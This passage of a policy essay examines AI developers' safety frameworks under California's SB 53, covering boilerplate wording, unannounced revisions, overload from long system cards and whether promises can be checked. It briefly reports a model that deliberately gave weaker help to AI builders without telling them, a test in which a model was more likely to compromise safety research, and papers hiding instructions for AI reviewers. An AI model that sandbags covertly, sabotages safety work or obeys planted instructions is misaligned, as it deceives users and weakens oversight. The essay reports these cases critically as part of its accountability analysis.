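The framework could still have made a difference. When managers are under pressure to keep going, a worried employee can cite an agreed threshold, and the company doesn't have to decide from scratch what counts as too dangerous. The breach may have made OpenAI willing to pause, while the framework may have determined when it paused and which controls it needed before resuming. OpenAI's internal discussions could show whether staff based their arguments on the framework or on the breach.

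A framework may also have changed a firm's conduct even if publishing it had no effect. Massachusetts plants acted on plans that the public never saw, so a developer might follow a private policy just as faithfully. Publication makes a difference if managers would have ignored or weakened a private policy. Anthropic's change to its security standard is a small piece of evidence here, since publication let critics see the change but didn't prevent it.

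It is even harder to tell how much the legal duty contributed. Anthropic and OpenAI added their 2025 safeguards before SB 53 became law, so a voluntary policy can be enough. OpenAI's pause came after the law took effect, but its framework already contained the relevant rule in 2025. The maximum fine of $1 million also seems too small to explain a decision that delayed work on a leading model, though OpenAI may have worried about lawsuits or stricter laws.

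The law is more likely to have changed developers that had promised less. METR found in December 2025 that Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a model's deployment but none for halting its development, and that Cohere and Naver had no capability thresholds. If such a developer was large enough for SB 53 to cover it, added a missing rule because of the law, and later followed that rule even when doing so hurt its interests, the case for the legal duty would be much stronger. If it paused development without such a rule, that would suggest that developers stop when they are frightened, regardless of what they have published.

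## Will the frameworks turn into boilerplate?

Some of the wording in safety frameworks is already boilerplate, meaning text so general that it would read the same whatever the developer did. Boilerplate appeared before any state required frameworks, so the new laws can't be the original cause. Developers' heavy revision of their frameworks looks like a more serious problem for now, because many of the revisions weaken existing commitments and readers often can't tell from the developer's own summary which commitments changed or how.

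Generic text, weaker commitments and unannounced changes are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. A developer with excellent safeguards may describe them in generic terms, and a precisely worded framework may commit its developer to very little. A developer can also announce that it is weakening a commitment, or strengthen one without announcing it.

### How researchers measure boilerplate

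Researchers use software to count features of the text in company reports, because there are tens of thousands of reports, too many to read. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) applied several such measures to American companies' annual reports. It counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year, and as "sticky" if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. It also measured specificity as the number of names, places, sums of money, percentages, dates and times relative to the length of the text.

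Suppose one AI developer writes, "We will conduct appropriate testing of our models before deployment and take appropriate action," and another writes, "Harbour Labs will let outside evaluators test every model for 20 days before release, starting in March 2027." The first sentence has no specific terms in its 14 words, so its specificity is zero. The second has three (the company's name, the 20 days and the date) in 18 words, or about 17 per 100 words.

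If three quarters of developers use the phrase "our models before deployment", all 14 words of the first sentence count as boilerplate. None of the words in Harbour Labs' sentence do if few other developers use its phrases. But if Harbour Labs repeats the sentence the following year, all 18 words count as sticky, even though the promise is as useful as before.

Suppose instead that Harbour Labs cuts the 20 days to 5. The evaluators lose three quarters of their time, but none of the measures changes. The sentence is as specific as before, still isn't boilerplate, and still counts as sticky because its first eight words are the same. Software of this kind can find generic text, but someone has to compare the promises themselves to see whether they have weakened.

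The specificity measure is crude, but it broadly matches human ratings. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, asked accounting students to rate how specific a sample of risk disclosures was. The correlation between the students' 94 ratings and the software's was 0.51.

### What happened to company reports

Annual reports became much longer and more generic. Dyer and colleagues studied 75,991 reports by 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The amounts of boilerplate and of text repeated from the previous year's report roughly tripled, so both grew faster than the reports did, and the reports became less specific. The trends were similar when the researchers followed the same companies throughout, and when they controlled for companies' size, complexity and losses.

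To find out what companies were adding, Dyer and colleagues used software that groups words into topics by which ones tend to appear together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for nearly all of the growth: the fair value of assets, internal financial controls, and risk factors (things that could go wrong for the company). Each topic expanded sharply when a new rule on it took effect.

The SEC's rule on risk factors, which has required a section on them in annual reports since 2005, is the most instructive for AI. Companies with volatile share prices had already written a lot about their risks, so the rule mainly made safer companies write more. The text these safer companies added had more boilerplate and repetition, and fewer numbers, than the text riskier companies added. The rule on fair value worked better in this respect, because companies with few intangible assets added much less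 text than those with many.

California's SB 53 resembles the risk-factor rule because every large developer has to address the same ten topics. Frameworks are therefore likely to be most generic on the topics where a developer has least to report. A developer may have little to report because its models pose little risk of that kind or because it has done little work on the problem, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

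Dyer and colleagues didn't test whether the longer reports were less useful. They point out that standard wording can even help readers by making an unusual sentence stand out. In *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, Miller (2017) also advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any one of their findings.

There is some direct evidence that specific text is more useful. Hope and colleagues examined the risk factors in 14,865 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011. Share prices moved slightly more when a company filed a report with more specific risk factors. Raising specificity by one standard deviation added 0.08 percentage points to an average movement of about 4%. Dates and sums of money seemed to matter most.

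Companies that write specific risk factors may also differ in other ways that affect their share prices. Hope and colleagues therefore tested whether the specificity of a company's 2006 risk factors was associated with market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section. They found no association, which makes it less likely that such differences explain the link between specificity and market reactions.

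They also looked at analysts at Morgan Stanley, who had to give an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation for each company. If analysts understand a company's risks, later surprises in its share price should be more likely when the gap between the two valuations is wide. This was true for companies that described their risk factors very specifically, but not for those that described them very generically. The sample was only 627 observations from one bank, but the analysts were expert readers, as most readers of safety frameworks are.

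Other researchers are more positive about the SEC's rule. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors, and that they wrote more about the kinds of risk they faced. This is compatible with the other findings, because a largely repetitive report can still contain some useful information.

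When companies copy most of last year's text, the few sentences they change may be the ones worth reading. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared successive reports from the same companies. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018), changes to the text had little immediate effect on a company's share price but strongly predicted later price changes. The changes to the text were visible on the day of filing, but most investors apparently didn't compare the two versions.

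Risk factors are an imperfect parallel for frameworks because they describe what might go wrong, not what a company does about it. A closer parallel is the description of cybersecurity processes that the SEC has required in companies' annual reports since late 2023. If these descriptions become more alike and less specific each year, that would be a stronger warning for AI than the history of risk factors.

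### Why companies write this way

American law shields a company from some lawsuits over its forecasts if the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary language". *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) argues that the risk factors the SEC requires may count as such language. Lawyers will then want warnings broad enough to cover whatever happens. "Attackers may gain access to our systems" covers every break-in, while a warning about one kind of attack leaves the company exposed to claims about the others.

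Liability can occasionally discourage boilerplate rather than encourage it. In 2015 investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair for discussing competition in its risk factors without naming its competitor Overstock. They could sue because they knew which fact was missing. Outsiders will find it harder to identify what an AI developer has left out of its framework.

Hope and colleagues found that companies that spent more on research wrote less specific risk factors, presumably to avoid helping competitors. They detected a market reaction to specific wording only at companies that reported no research spending. Frontier developers are among the most research-intensive companies in the world, so these findings are a bad sign for their frameworks.

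A company may also be vague to avoid alarming people. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* describes experiments in which specific information about a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, while specific information about its consequences made them less willing. The consequences covered by a safety framework include mass deaths, so a developer that wants to sell shares has a reason not to describe them in detail.

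Copying is often the safest choice for the person drafting the document, because wording that has survived scrutiny elsewhere carries less risk than new wording, especially when the law doesn't say how much detail is enough. Officials can object to generic wording. An SEC reviewer once told Eagle Materials, a building materials company, that its warning about the value of its pension assets was "too broad and generic", and questioned why the risk was unique to the company. SB 53 doesn't set up a similar routine review of frameworks, although Europe's AI Office could send such comments privately.

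### How generic the AI documents already are

California's law on training data, AB 2013, shows how quickly a new AI disclosure can become generic. The bill originally required developers to describe their datasets. After industry objected, legislators changed the requirement to a "high-level summary" and let developers give general ranges for the amount of data. Shen and colleagues looked at how companies responded when the law took effect in January 2026.

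OpenAI posted a short document saying that it used "a variety of data sources", including public data, data from partners and information from users and trainers. The passage that Shen and colleagues quote contains no names, numbers or dates, and almost any large developer could have published it. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, though Google did say that its datasets may include copyrighted material.

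Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address each of the law's requirements. The law therefore allowed generic disclosures but didn't require them. Shen and colleagues thought that even Anthropic's document was too general to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers train models. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forced companies to reveal trade secrets and violated their freedom of speech.

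Safety frameworks are longer and more substantive than most of these summaries, but they are often vague on the most important points. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for SaferAI, with results ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development.

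| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Judging by the right-hand column, vagueness would be easiest to fix in governance. A developer could greatly improve its governance score by copying its competitors, for instance by naming a senior executive responsible for risk. Copying how they analyse risk would help much less, partly because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

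Low scores don't always indicate boilerplate. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audits, but that is an omission, whereas promising to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word is generic. A young industry was also bound to score badly against criteria from aviation and nuclear power. But Stelling and colleagues concluded that the vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict what a developer will do or to judge afterwards whether it kept its word. They thought the frameworks might work better for companies' own planning than for holding companies to account.

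### What changes when developers revise a framework

A score describes a framework at one moment. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how frameworks change, using those published by twelve developers, seven of which had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, containing 710 commitments in total, and recorded whether each commitment stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new.

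A change counted as material if it affected how the commitment binds the developer. Such a change might alter the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how firmly the developer is bound, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result. For example, changing "must" to "may" was material, but renumbering a section was not.

Zhu then asked what someone would learn from reading only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. If the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction, the change was announced. If the account mentioned the commitment or the general area but not what had happened to it, the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

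- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Developers had published an account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30%. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. The other four pairs were all xAI's, and Zhu found no account of any of those revisions.

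Some of Zhu's examples show why generic, weaker and unannounced need separate columns.

| Revision | More generic? | Weaker? | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026: the rule for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, February 2026: discussions of how to improve the framework went from every six months to every twelve | No | Yes | Partly: the changelog mentions "adjusting" the schedule |
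| Google DeepMind, September 2025: a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research lost its number | Yes | Yes | Partly: the announcement says that DeepMind "sharpened" its definitions |
| OpenAI, April 2025: a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access became a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, June 2026: a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a test became a general standard of acceptable risk | Yes | Yes | No account published |

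Google DeepMind's threshold used to cover a model that could accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". Under the old wording, an outsider who estimated that the pace of progress had doubled could have argued that the model had reached the threshold. Now DeepMind can reply that a doubling isn't substantial, or that it uses a different comparison period. The new threshold also covers only a model that someone has already used to accelerate progress in this way, whereas the old one covered a model that "can" do so.

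Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The frameworks didn't necessarily become weaker overall, because developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision alone. With these additions included, the 230 changes are just under half of all material changes. Zhu's count of 230 includes changes that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but excluding them only lowers the 75% to 70%. Zhu didn't weight commitments by importance, so a promise to stop training a dangerous model counted the same as a promise to hold a meeting.

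Developers announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the gap appeared in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers were about equally likely to leave out a weakening or a strengthening completely. But with weakenings, they more often mentioned the general area without saying that the commitment had become weaker, as Microsoft did with its schedule. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and notes that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about what they have added.

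Writing more didn't seem to help. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision was more than 14,000 words long, but by the strict measure 67% of the material changes were still silent. Developers that listed more separate changes tended to do better, though eight pairs are too few to be confident of this.

Publishing a redline, a copy with every edit marked, solves most of the problem. In one Anthropic revision that Zhu checked, the redline showed all five material changes, while a reader of the company's written summaries would have missed two. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026. A redline also doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones, so the reader still has to do that.

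Frameworks sometimes change without a new version number to alert readers. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a slightly different text, still labeled version 1.1. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, but Meta deleted the words "match or", so the new text covered only models that would exceed them.

The separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law has the opposite problem. Its changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic had removed the first three from its website by the time Zhu looked for them. The entry for March 2026 says that Anthropic revised its risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the old text, readers can't tell from this boilerplate whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

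### How far to trust these figures

The lenient rate of 30% is much less reliable than the strict rate of 64%. Language models did most of the initial coding, and Zhu was the only human who checked it. When other models coded a sample, their codes mostly matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but much less on whether the developer had announced them. The lenient rate was 53% after an early round of checks, and re-examining the disputed cases lowered it to 30%. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, which is a minor concern because the study includes Anthropic.

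The rates also depend on what counts as one change. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%, because a section counted as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. There is no comparable figure for other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high. I expect most corporate changelogs would do badly on this test, but few other corporate policies determine whether a company may release a dangerous product.

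### Whether the law makes things worse

SB 53 doesn't seem to have made revisions easier to follow. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped. This isn't surprising, because SB 53 doesn't make developers list their changes. Even the changelog that the European Code requires can arguably consist of lines as general as Microsoft's.

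There is also little sign yet that fear of fines is making promises vaguer. Some developers have dropped numbers, but the timing and the companies involved don't fit that explanation very well. Google DeepMind removed its "2x" figure a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, though it may have expected the law. In July 2026 the Korean company Naver dropped a rule that it would reassess a model whose performance had increased sixfold, and SB 53 probably doesn't cover Naver. xAI's change in June 2026 fits better, but a single case could easily have another cause.

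Regulation can also weaken promises by giving companies that exceed the legal minimum a reason to cut back to it. Microsoft moved its scheduled reviews from every six months to every twelve, the longest interval the European Code allows, and wrote in its changelog that it had adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations".

There are also good reasons to think frameworks won't become boilerplate as annual reports have. Thousands of companies file annual reports, but only about a dozen developers have frameworks, so specialists can read every one. SaferAI also publicly quotes the vague passages, which makes generic wording more embarrassing in a framework than in an annual report's risk factors.

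Frameworks aren't yet stale either. In the revisions that Zhu traced, developers materially changed more than half of their existing commitments. In the median annual report that Dyer and colleagues studied, by contrast, about two thirds of the words were in sentences that repeated a phrase from the year before. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that readers of frameworks currently have more trouble keeping up with changes than finding them.

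The frameworks may not stay detailed. Developers wrote the early ones mainly as voluntary policies, and lawyers will probably have more influence over documents that a state can enforce. Anthropic maintains one framework of each kind, so comparing the two over time could test this. If its voluntary policy stays detailed while its compliance framework becomes more generic, legal liability would be the most likely reason.

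## Will readers be overloaded?

Specialists can still keep up, though they have begun to skip pages. The frameworks are short. Most of the reading is in the system cards and risk reports that go with them, and one developer published well over 2,000 pages of these in 2026. A regulator could hire a few people to read them, but a newspaper or a small watchdog would struggle.

### How much there is to read

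The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has 21 pages and about 10,000 words, which take roughly 40 minutes to read. Anthropic's system cards are far longer. The one for Claude Opus 4 had 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the card before it, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *System Card*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is harder to measure because it is a web page without numbered pages.

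| System card | Published | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 245 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 246 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 145 |
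| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 194 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 212 |

The lengths for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from the page numbers in Anthropic's own cards. The figure for Fable 5 comes from Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The rest come from three other bloggers: dave-engineer (2025), *Claude Opus 4.5 system card*; ypyl (2026), *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*; and plzai, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. The cards published since June have all been shorter than the one for Fable 5, so new cards aren't always longer.

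Anthropic released at least four more models or pairs of models by mid-November. It also published a 186-page Risk Report in August and, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), a 53-page report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Its framework went through five versions between February and July.

The reading time estimate is based on 300 words per page of a card or report, which is about what the cards contain, and the 250 words a minute used earlier for privacy policies. It also assumes that the four later cards were as long as the average of the three before them, and that every version of the framework was as long as July's.

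| Anthropic's documents, 2026 | Pages | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Eight system cards, February to 1 September | 1,805 | 36 |
| Four later system cards | 736 | 15 |
| Sabotage report and August Risk Report | 239 | 5 |
| Five versions of the framework | 105 | 3 |
| Total | 2,885 | 59 |

The total leaves out Anthropic's first Risk Report, its separate compliance framework and its blog posts, so it is probably a little low.

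Suppose a regulator has to follow twelve developers. If the other eleven each publish a third as much as Anthropic, one official could read everything in about 275 hours, or seven working weeks. If they all publish as much as Anthropic, it would take about 710 hours, or 18 weeks. If each hour of reading leads to three more of comparing versions, asking questions and writing up the answers, the whole job would occupy one or two full-time officials. A state that can't spare two people for this work is short of staff, and shorter documents wouldn't help much.

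The documents are also published close together. Anthropic published 477 pages of system cards in ten days in April. A journalist writing about a new model has a day or two, so they can't spread nine and a half hours of reading over the month.

Readers don't need every page. In the Fable 5 card, the tests required by Anthropic's framework and the section on cyberattacks are on pages 15 to 68, and the assessment of whether the model behaves as intended is on pages 98 to 216. Someone interested in catastrophic risk could read both in about three and a half hours. They could skip the 56 pages of capability scores and the appendix's list of websites the model could not visit during an exam.

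### What length does to readers

Troy Paredes, a law professor who later served as an SEC commissioner, made the best-known argument about overload in securities law in *Blinded by the Light* (2003). He drew on psychological research suggesting that as people get more information, they start to use cruder rules of thumb and eventually make worse decisions than they would have made with less. He thought this could happen to professional analysts as well as amateurs. In a 2015 essay for The Regulatory Review, he complained that company filings contained too much repetition and too much information investors couldn't use.

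Later studies of company filings partly support him. Brian Miller (2010), in *The Effects of Reporting Complexity on Small and Large Investor Trading*, found that people traded less around longer and less readable annual reports, mainly because small investors held back. Lehavy, Li and Merkley (2011), in *The Effect of Annual Report Readability on Analyst Following and the Properties of Their Earnings Forecasts*, found that less readable reports attracted more analysts, but their forecasts were less accurate and varied more. So experts do step in when a document is hard to read, but they don't fully make up for the difficulty. However, complicated companies tend to write complicated reports, and their earnings would be hard to forecast even if the reports were clear.

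Privacy policies show how a new law can give readers more to read. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, requires companies to explain their use of personal data in clear and plain language. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden et al., 2020) compared earlier and later versions of policies from 6,278 websites. The later versions were considerably longer and covered more of the topics the law required, but often in less specific terms. The ten topics that California requires frameworks to cover could have the same effect.

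Expert readers of AI documents complain about length. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a detailed commentary on that system card, says it glosses over whatever had not changed much and skips various other things. This is a sensible way to read the fourth such document in about two months, but it depends on the reader noticing what has changed.

But experts also want the detail. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz complained about having another 186 pages to read but called almost all of the material meaningfully new. His digest, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, came to 12,346 words. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this section of the previous Risk Report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low.

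Some readers get through long documents quickly. Anthropic disclosed in the Fable 5 system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people building frontier AI and would not tell them. A reader named Jonathon Ready spotted this, and Willison wrote about it within a day of publication. Researchers were furious, and Anthropic backed down. By 11 June, the changelog in the *System Card* (2026) described a different safeguard, under which a weaker model answers and the user is told.

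A disclosure on page 13 of a 319-page document changed a company's conduct in two days, faster than anything in the older research. But it had the advantages of appearing in the introduction and angering customers who stood to lose something.

The August Risk Report is a harder test. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the report, although it appeared in the fourth section rather than among the headline findings. Even so, a security specialist mentioned the gap one day after publication, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026).

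These cases probably make readers look better than they are, because passages that everyone missed don't get written about. They suggest that where a developer puts a fact matters as much as the length of the document. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It criticises Anthropic for reporting declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its main example is a British government test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research.

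The criticism is fair on that point, because the card's two-page executive summary omits the result. It is less fair on another of their examples, the model's worsened handling of self-harm, which the summary does include. Readers can miss good news too. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), described Opus 5's resistance to hidden malicious instructions, which was on page 73, as "a bit buried in the system card".

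### Whether machines can do the reading

Current language models can read a whole system card at once, so software might remove the problem. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev tested a similar idea in *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) by having ChatGPT summarise companies' discussions of their own results and transcripts of their calls with analysts. The summaries were much shorter, but their tone explained share-price movements better than the tone of the originals did. The more a company's text could be shortened, the less efficiently its share price seemed to reflect information.

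The researchers could use share prices to test whether a summary had kept what mattered. No such test exists for frameworks, and their meaning often depends on a single qualification. Suppose a developer promises to pause development "unless a competitor has released a comparable model". A summary that omits the exception turns a conditional promise into an unconditional one. Many human specialists made a similar mistake about Anthropic's old policy.

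Language models have been prone to this kind of error. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee examined ten models' summaries of scientific texts, 4,900 in all. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to state a finding more broadly than the original did, and asking for accuracy made the problem worse. Today's models are much more capable and may do better, but in Zhu's 2026 study of framework revisions, a person still had to correct the models' coding, especially on whether a developer had announced a change.

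Companies may also change what they write once they know that machines are reading. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that automated downloads of American company reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that sound negative in finance, which investors could use to program their software. Companies with many machine readers then used those words less, relative to negative words from an older, general-purpose list. This comparison makes the result convincing, because a company that just had better news should have used fewer words from both lists.

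People have already tried cruder methods on language models. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, concealed by methods such as white text on a white background. An AI developer would be foolish to try this in a mandatory disclosure that carries penalties for misleading statements. But it could legally open each section with a reassuring sentence, and a model's summary might repeat that sentence and omit an unfavorable result three pages later.

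Using AI to summarise safety documents also creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that write the longest ones make many of the best summarisers. For example, an official might ask Claude to find problems in its own system card. Anthropic already includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment in its system cards, but that review can't count as an independent opinion.

It is safer to use software to find relevant passages than to replace reading. If an official asks where a developer discusses the theft of model weights and then opens the pages the software lists, any wrong result will be obvious. Missed passages would be harder to notice, so the official would still want to search in more than one way. This could save many of the 59 hours while still letting officials form their own views from the text.

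### When companies complain about the load

A law that requires heavy reporting can also lose political support. The EU's 2022 sustainability reporting directive would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies, and its standards had more than 1,000 separate items for them to consider. The first companies began publishing their reports in early 2025. That February, the European Commission proposed exempting about 80% of the covered companies, and in April the EU postponed reporting by two years for most of those that had not yet started.

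The final cuts, which the EU adopted in early 2026, went further. The duty now generally applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, also proposed removing 61% of the mandatory items.

The complaints that led the EU to scale back its reporting rules were about the cost of writing the reports and Europe's competitiveness. Many investors, who were among the intended readers, asked the EU to keep most of the rules, so reader overload doesn't seem to have caused the change. Evidence that the reports had failed didn't cause it either, since the first ones had barely appeared.

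The AI laws are less exposed to this kind of reversal because they cover only a handful of very rich companies. A firm with $500 million in revenue can't plausibly call a 21-page framework a heavy burden. But an industry that wants Congress to override the state laws could cite thousands of pages of paperwork as a reason, even though developers chose to write most of them. Legislators who want the laws to last have good reason to ask for a few comparable facts before asking for more text.

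### Shorter, or easier to compare?

Some of the best evidence is for using a fixed template. In 2009 American regulators issued a standard form for banks' privacy notices, with the same questions in the same order. This allowed Cranor, Leon and Ur (2016), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices*, to compare 6,191 institutions automatically. They found large differences between similar banks, and some banks appeared to deny customers a choice the law required. Few customers would have discovered this from their own bank's notice.

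AI developers lack a common form, although Anthropic has gradually moved towards one of its own. Its cards from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 have the same eight main sections in the same order, so a returning reader knows where to look. The next step would be for all developers to answer the same questions, such as how many days outside evaluators had and whether they tested the model without its safeguards. A template would suit facts like these much better than a long argument about whether a model is safe, but developers should still publish that argument.

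Short summaries save time, but they may not improve decisions. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011) gave Harvard employees either full fund documents or a shorter version. Those given the shorter version spent less time choosing and chose about equally well. This is a good result for busy readers, though it partly reflects how little people got from the full documents.

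Anthropic (2026) summarises each model's card on its Transparency Hub, including some bad news. For example, it reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was worse than its predecessor at sticking to what it believed under pressure. The page covers so many models that it is about 160,000 characters long, or nearly two hours' reading. A larger weakness is that the developer decides what goes into the summary, as the missing British test result showed.

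A list of changes would save the most time for specialists who have read the previous version, but it needs to separate important changes from trivial ones. In the Fable 5 card, the changelog entry about the abandoned safeguard comes after entries on American spelling and minor formatting. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists a test score correction, from 70.7% to 70.6%, just before one that adds the word "frontier" to a promise about future models. Anthropic explained that the new wording matched its original commitment, but the added word narrows which models the promise covers.

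Automatic trackers have the same problem. In September 2026 ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' documents, reported an update to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card in which OpenAI had replaced two links with another one. Such alerts help only if someone filters them, and that person can't rely on developers' own accounts, which leave many material changes unclear. If the law required developers to publish a redline with the material changes listed first, complying would take a developer almost no work.

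The remaining option is to write different versions for different readers. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires it to share an unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Other staff see a lightly redacted version, and the public sees a more heavily redacted one. Outside reviewers can divide the unredacted report between them. METR's experience suggests that fuller access is useful. METR used non-public material in its review of the February report, then published a second review (METR, 2026) anticipating changes that Anthropic planned to make in response.

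The public version risks becoming an afterthought. The US tax authority read fewer public filings once companies had to tell it more in private, and officials who have the complete framework may likewise stop caring what the public one contains. Separate versions work best if the public one includes every promise and result that can be published without endangering anyone, and the private one only adds to it. Europe's Code lets developers leave out far more than that, since they can publish only a summary and sometimes nothing.

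## Can published promises be checked and enforced?

Outsiders can check a promise if keeping or breaking it leaves evidence they can see, such as a date, a document or a break-in at another company. Many promises in safety frameworks leave no such evidence. Enforcing promises is even harder. California's maximum fine equals only minutes of revenue for a large developer, and when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on older laws.

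### Food labels and factory emissions

American regulators could check vitamin labels because anyone can buy a packet of food and send it to a laboratory. In 1994 they found this way that 48% of sampled products had wrong vitamin figures. They later stopped random sampling, and Shen and colleagues explain that this in practice left labelling to the companies.

Competitors did some of the checking instead. American shoppers can't sue a food company under the federal labelling rules, but a business can sue a rival whose false claims harm it. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over Coca-Cola's claims about pomegranate juice, while the FTC investigated POM's own claims that pomegranates prevent disease. An AI developer might similarly sue a rival that exaggerated its safeguards. The developer would have the expertise to judge the claim, but it would struggle to find out what the rival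 did internally and would invite the same scrutiny of itself.

Factory emissions reports can be checked in a different way, against air measurements. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared what American plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with readings from government air monitors. The readings did not always show the large reductions that plants reported. Several plants may share the same air, so monitor readings can't easily identify which plant misreported, but they can show that the reported reductions as a whole look too large.

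Both checks relied on a quantity that someone other than the firm could measure. Some of developers' promises involve such a quantity, but many don't.

| A developer promises to | Who could check | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Anyone | The developer's website |
| Make its public model refuse to help with weapons | Anyone who can use the model | Time and expertise to try many requests |
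| Give outside evaluators 20 days before release | The evaluators | A calendar |
| Run a particular test before release | Employees or an auditor | The test records |
| Protect model weights to a stated standard | Employees or a security auditor | Access to the company's systems |
| Pause if the risk becomes "unacceptable" | Nobody | A definition of "unacceptable" |

Better access wouldn't make it possible to check a promise whose terms are undefined. The first public dispute under SB 53 was partly about undefined terms.

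### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

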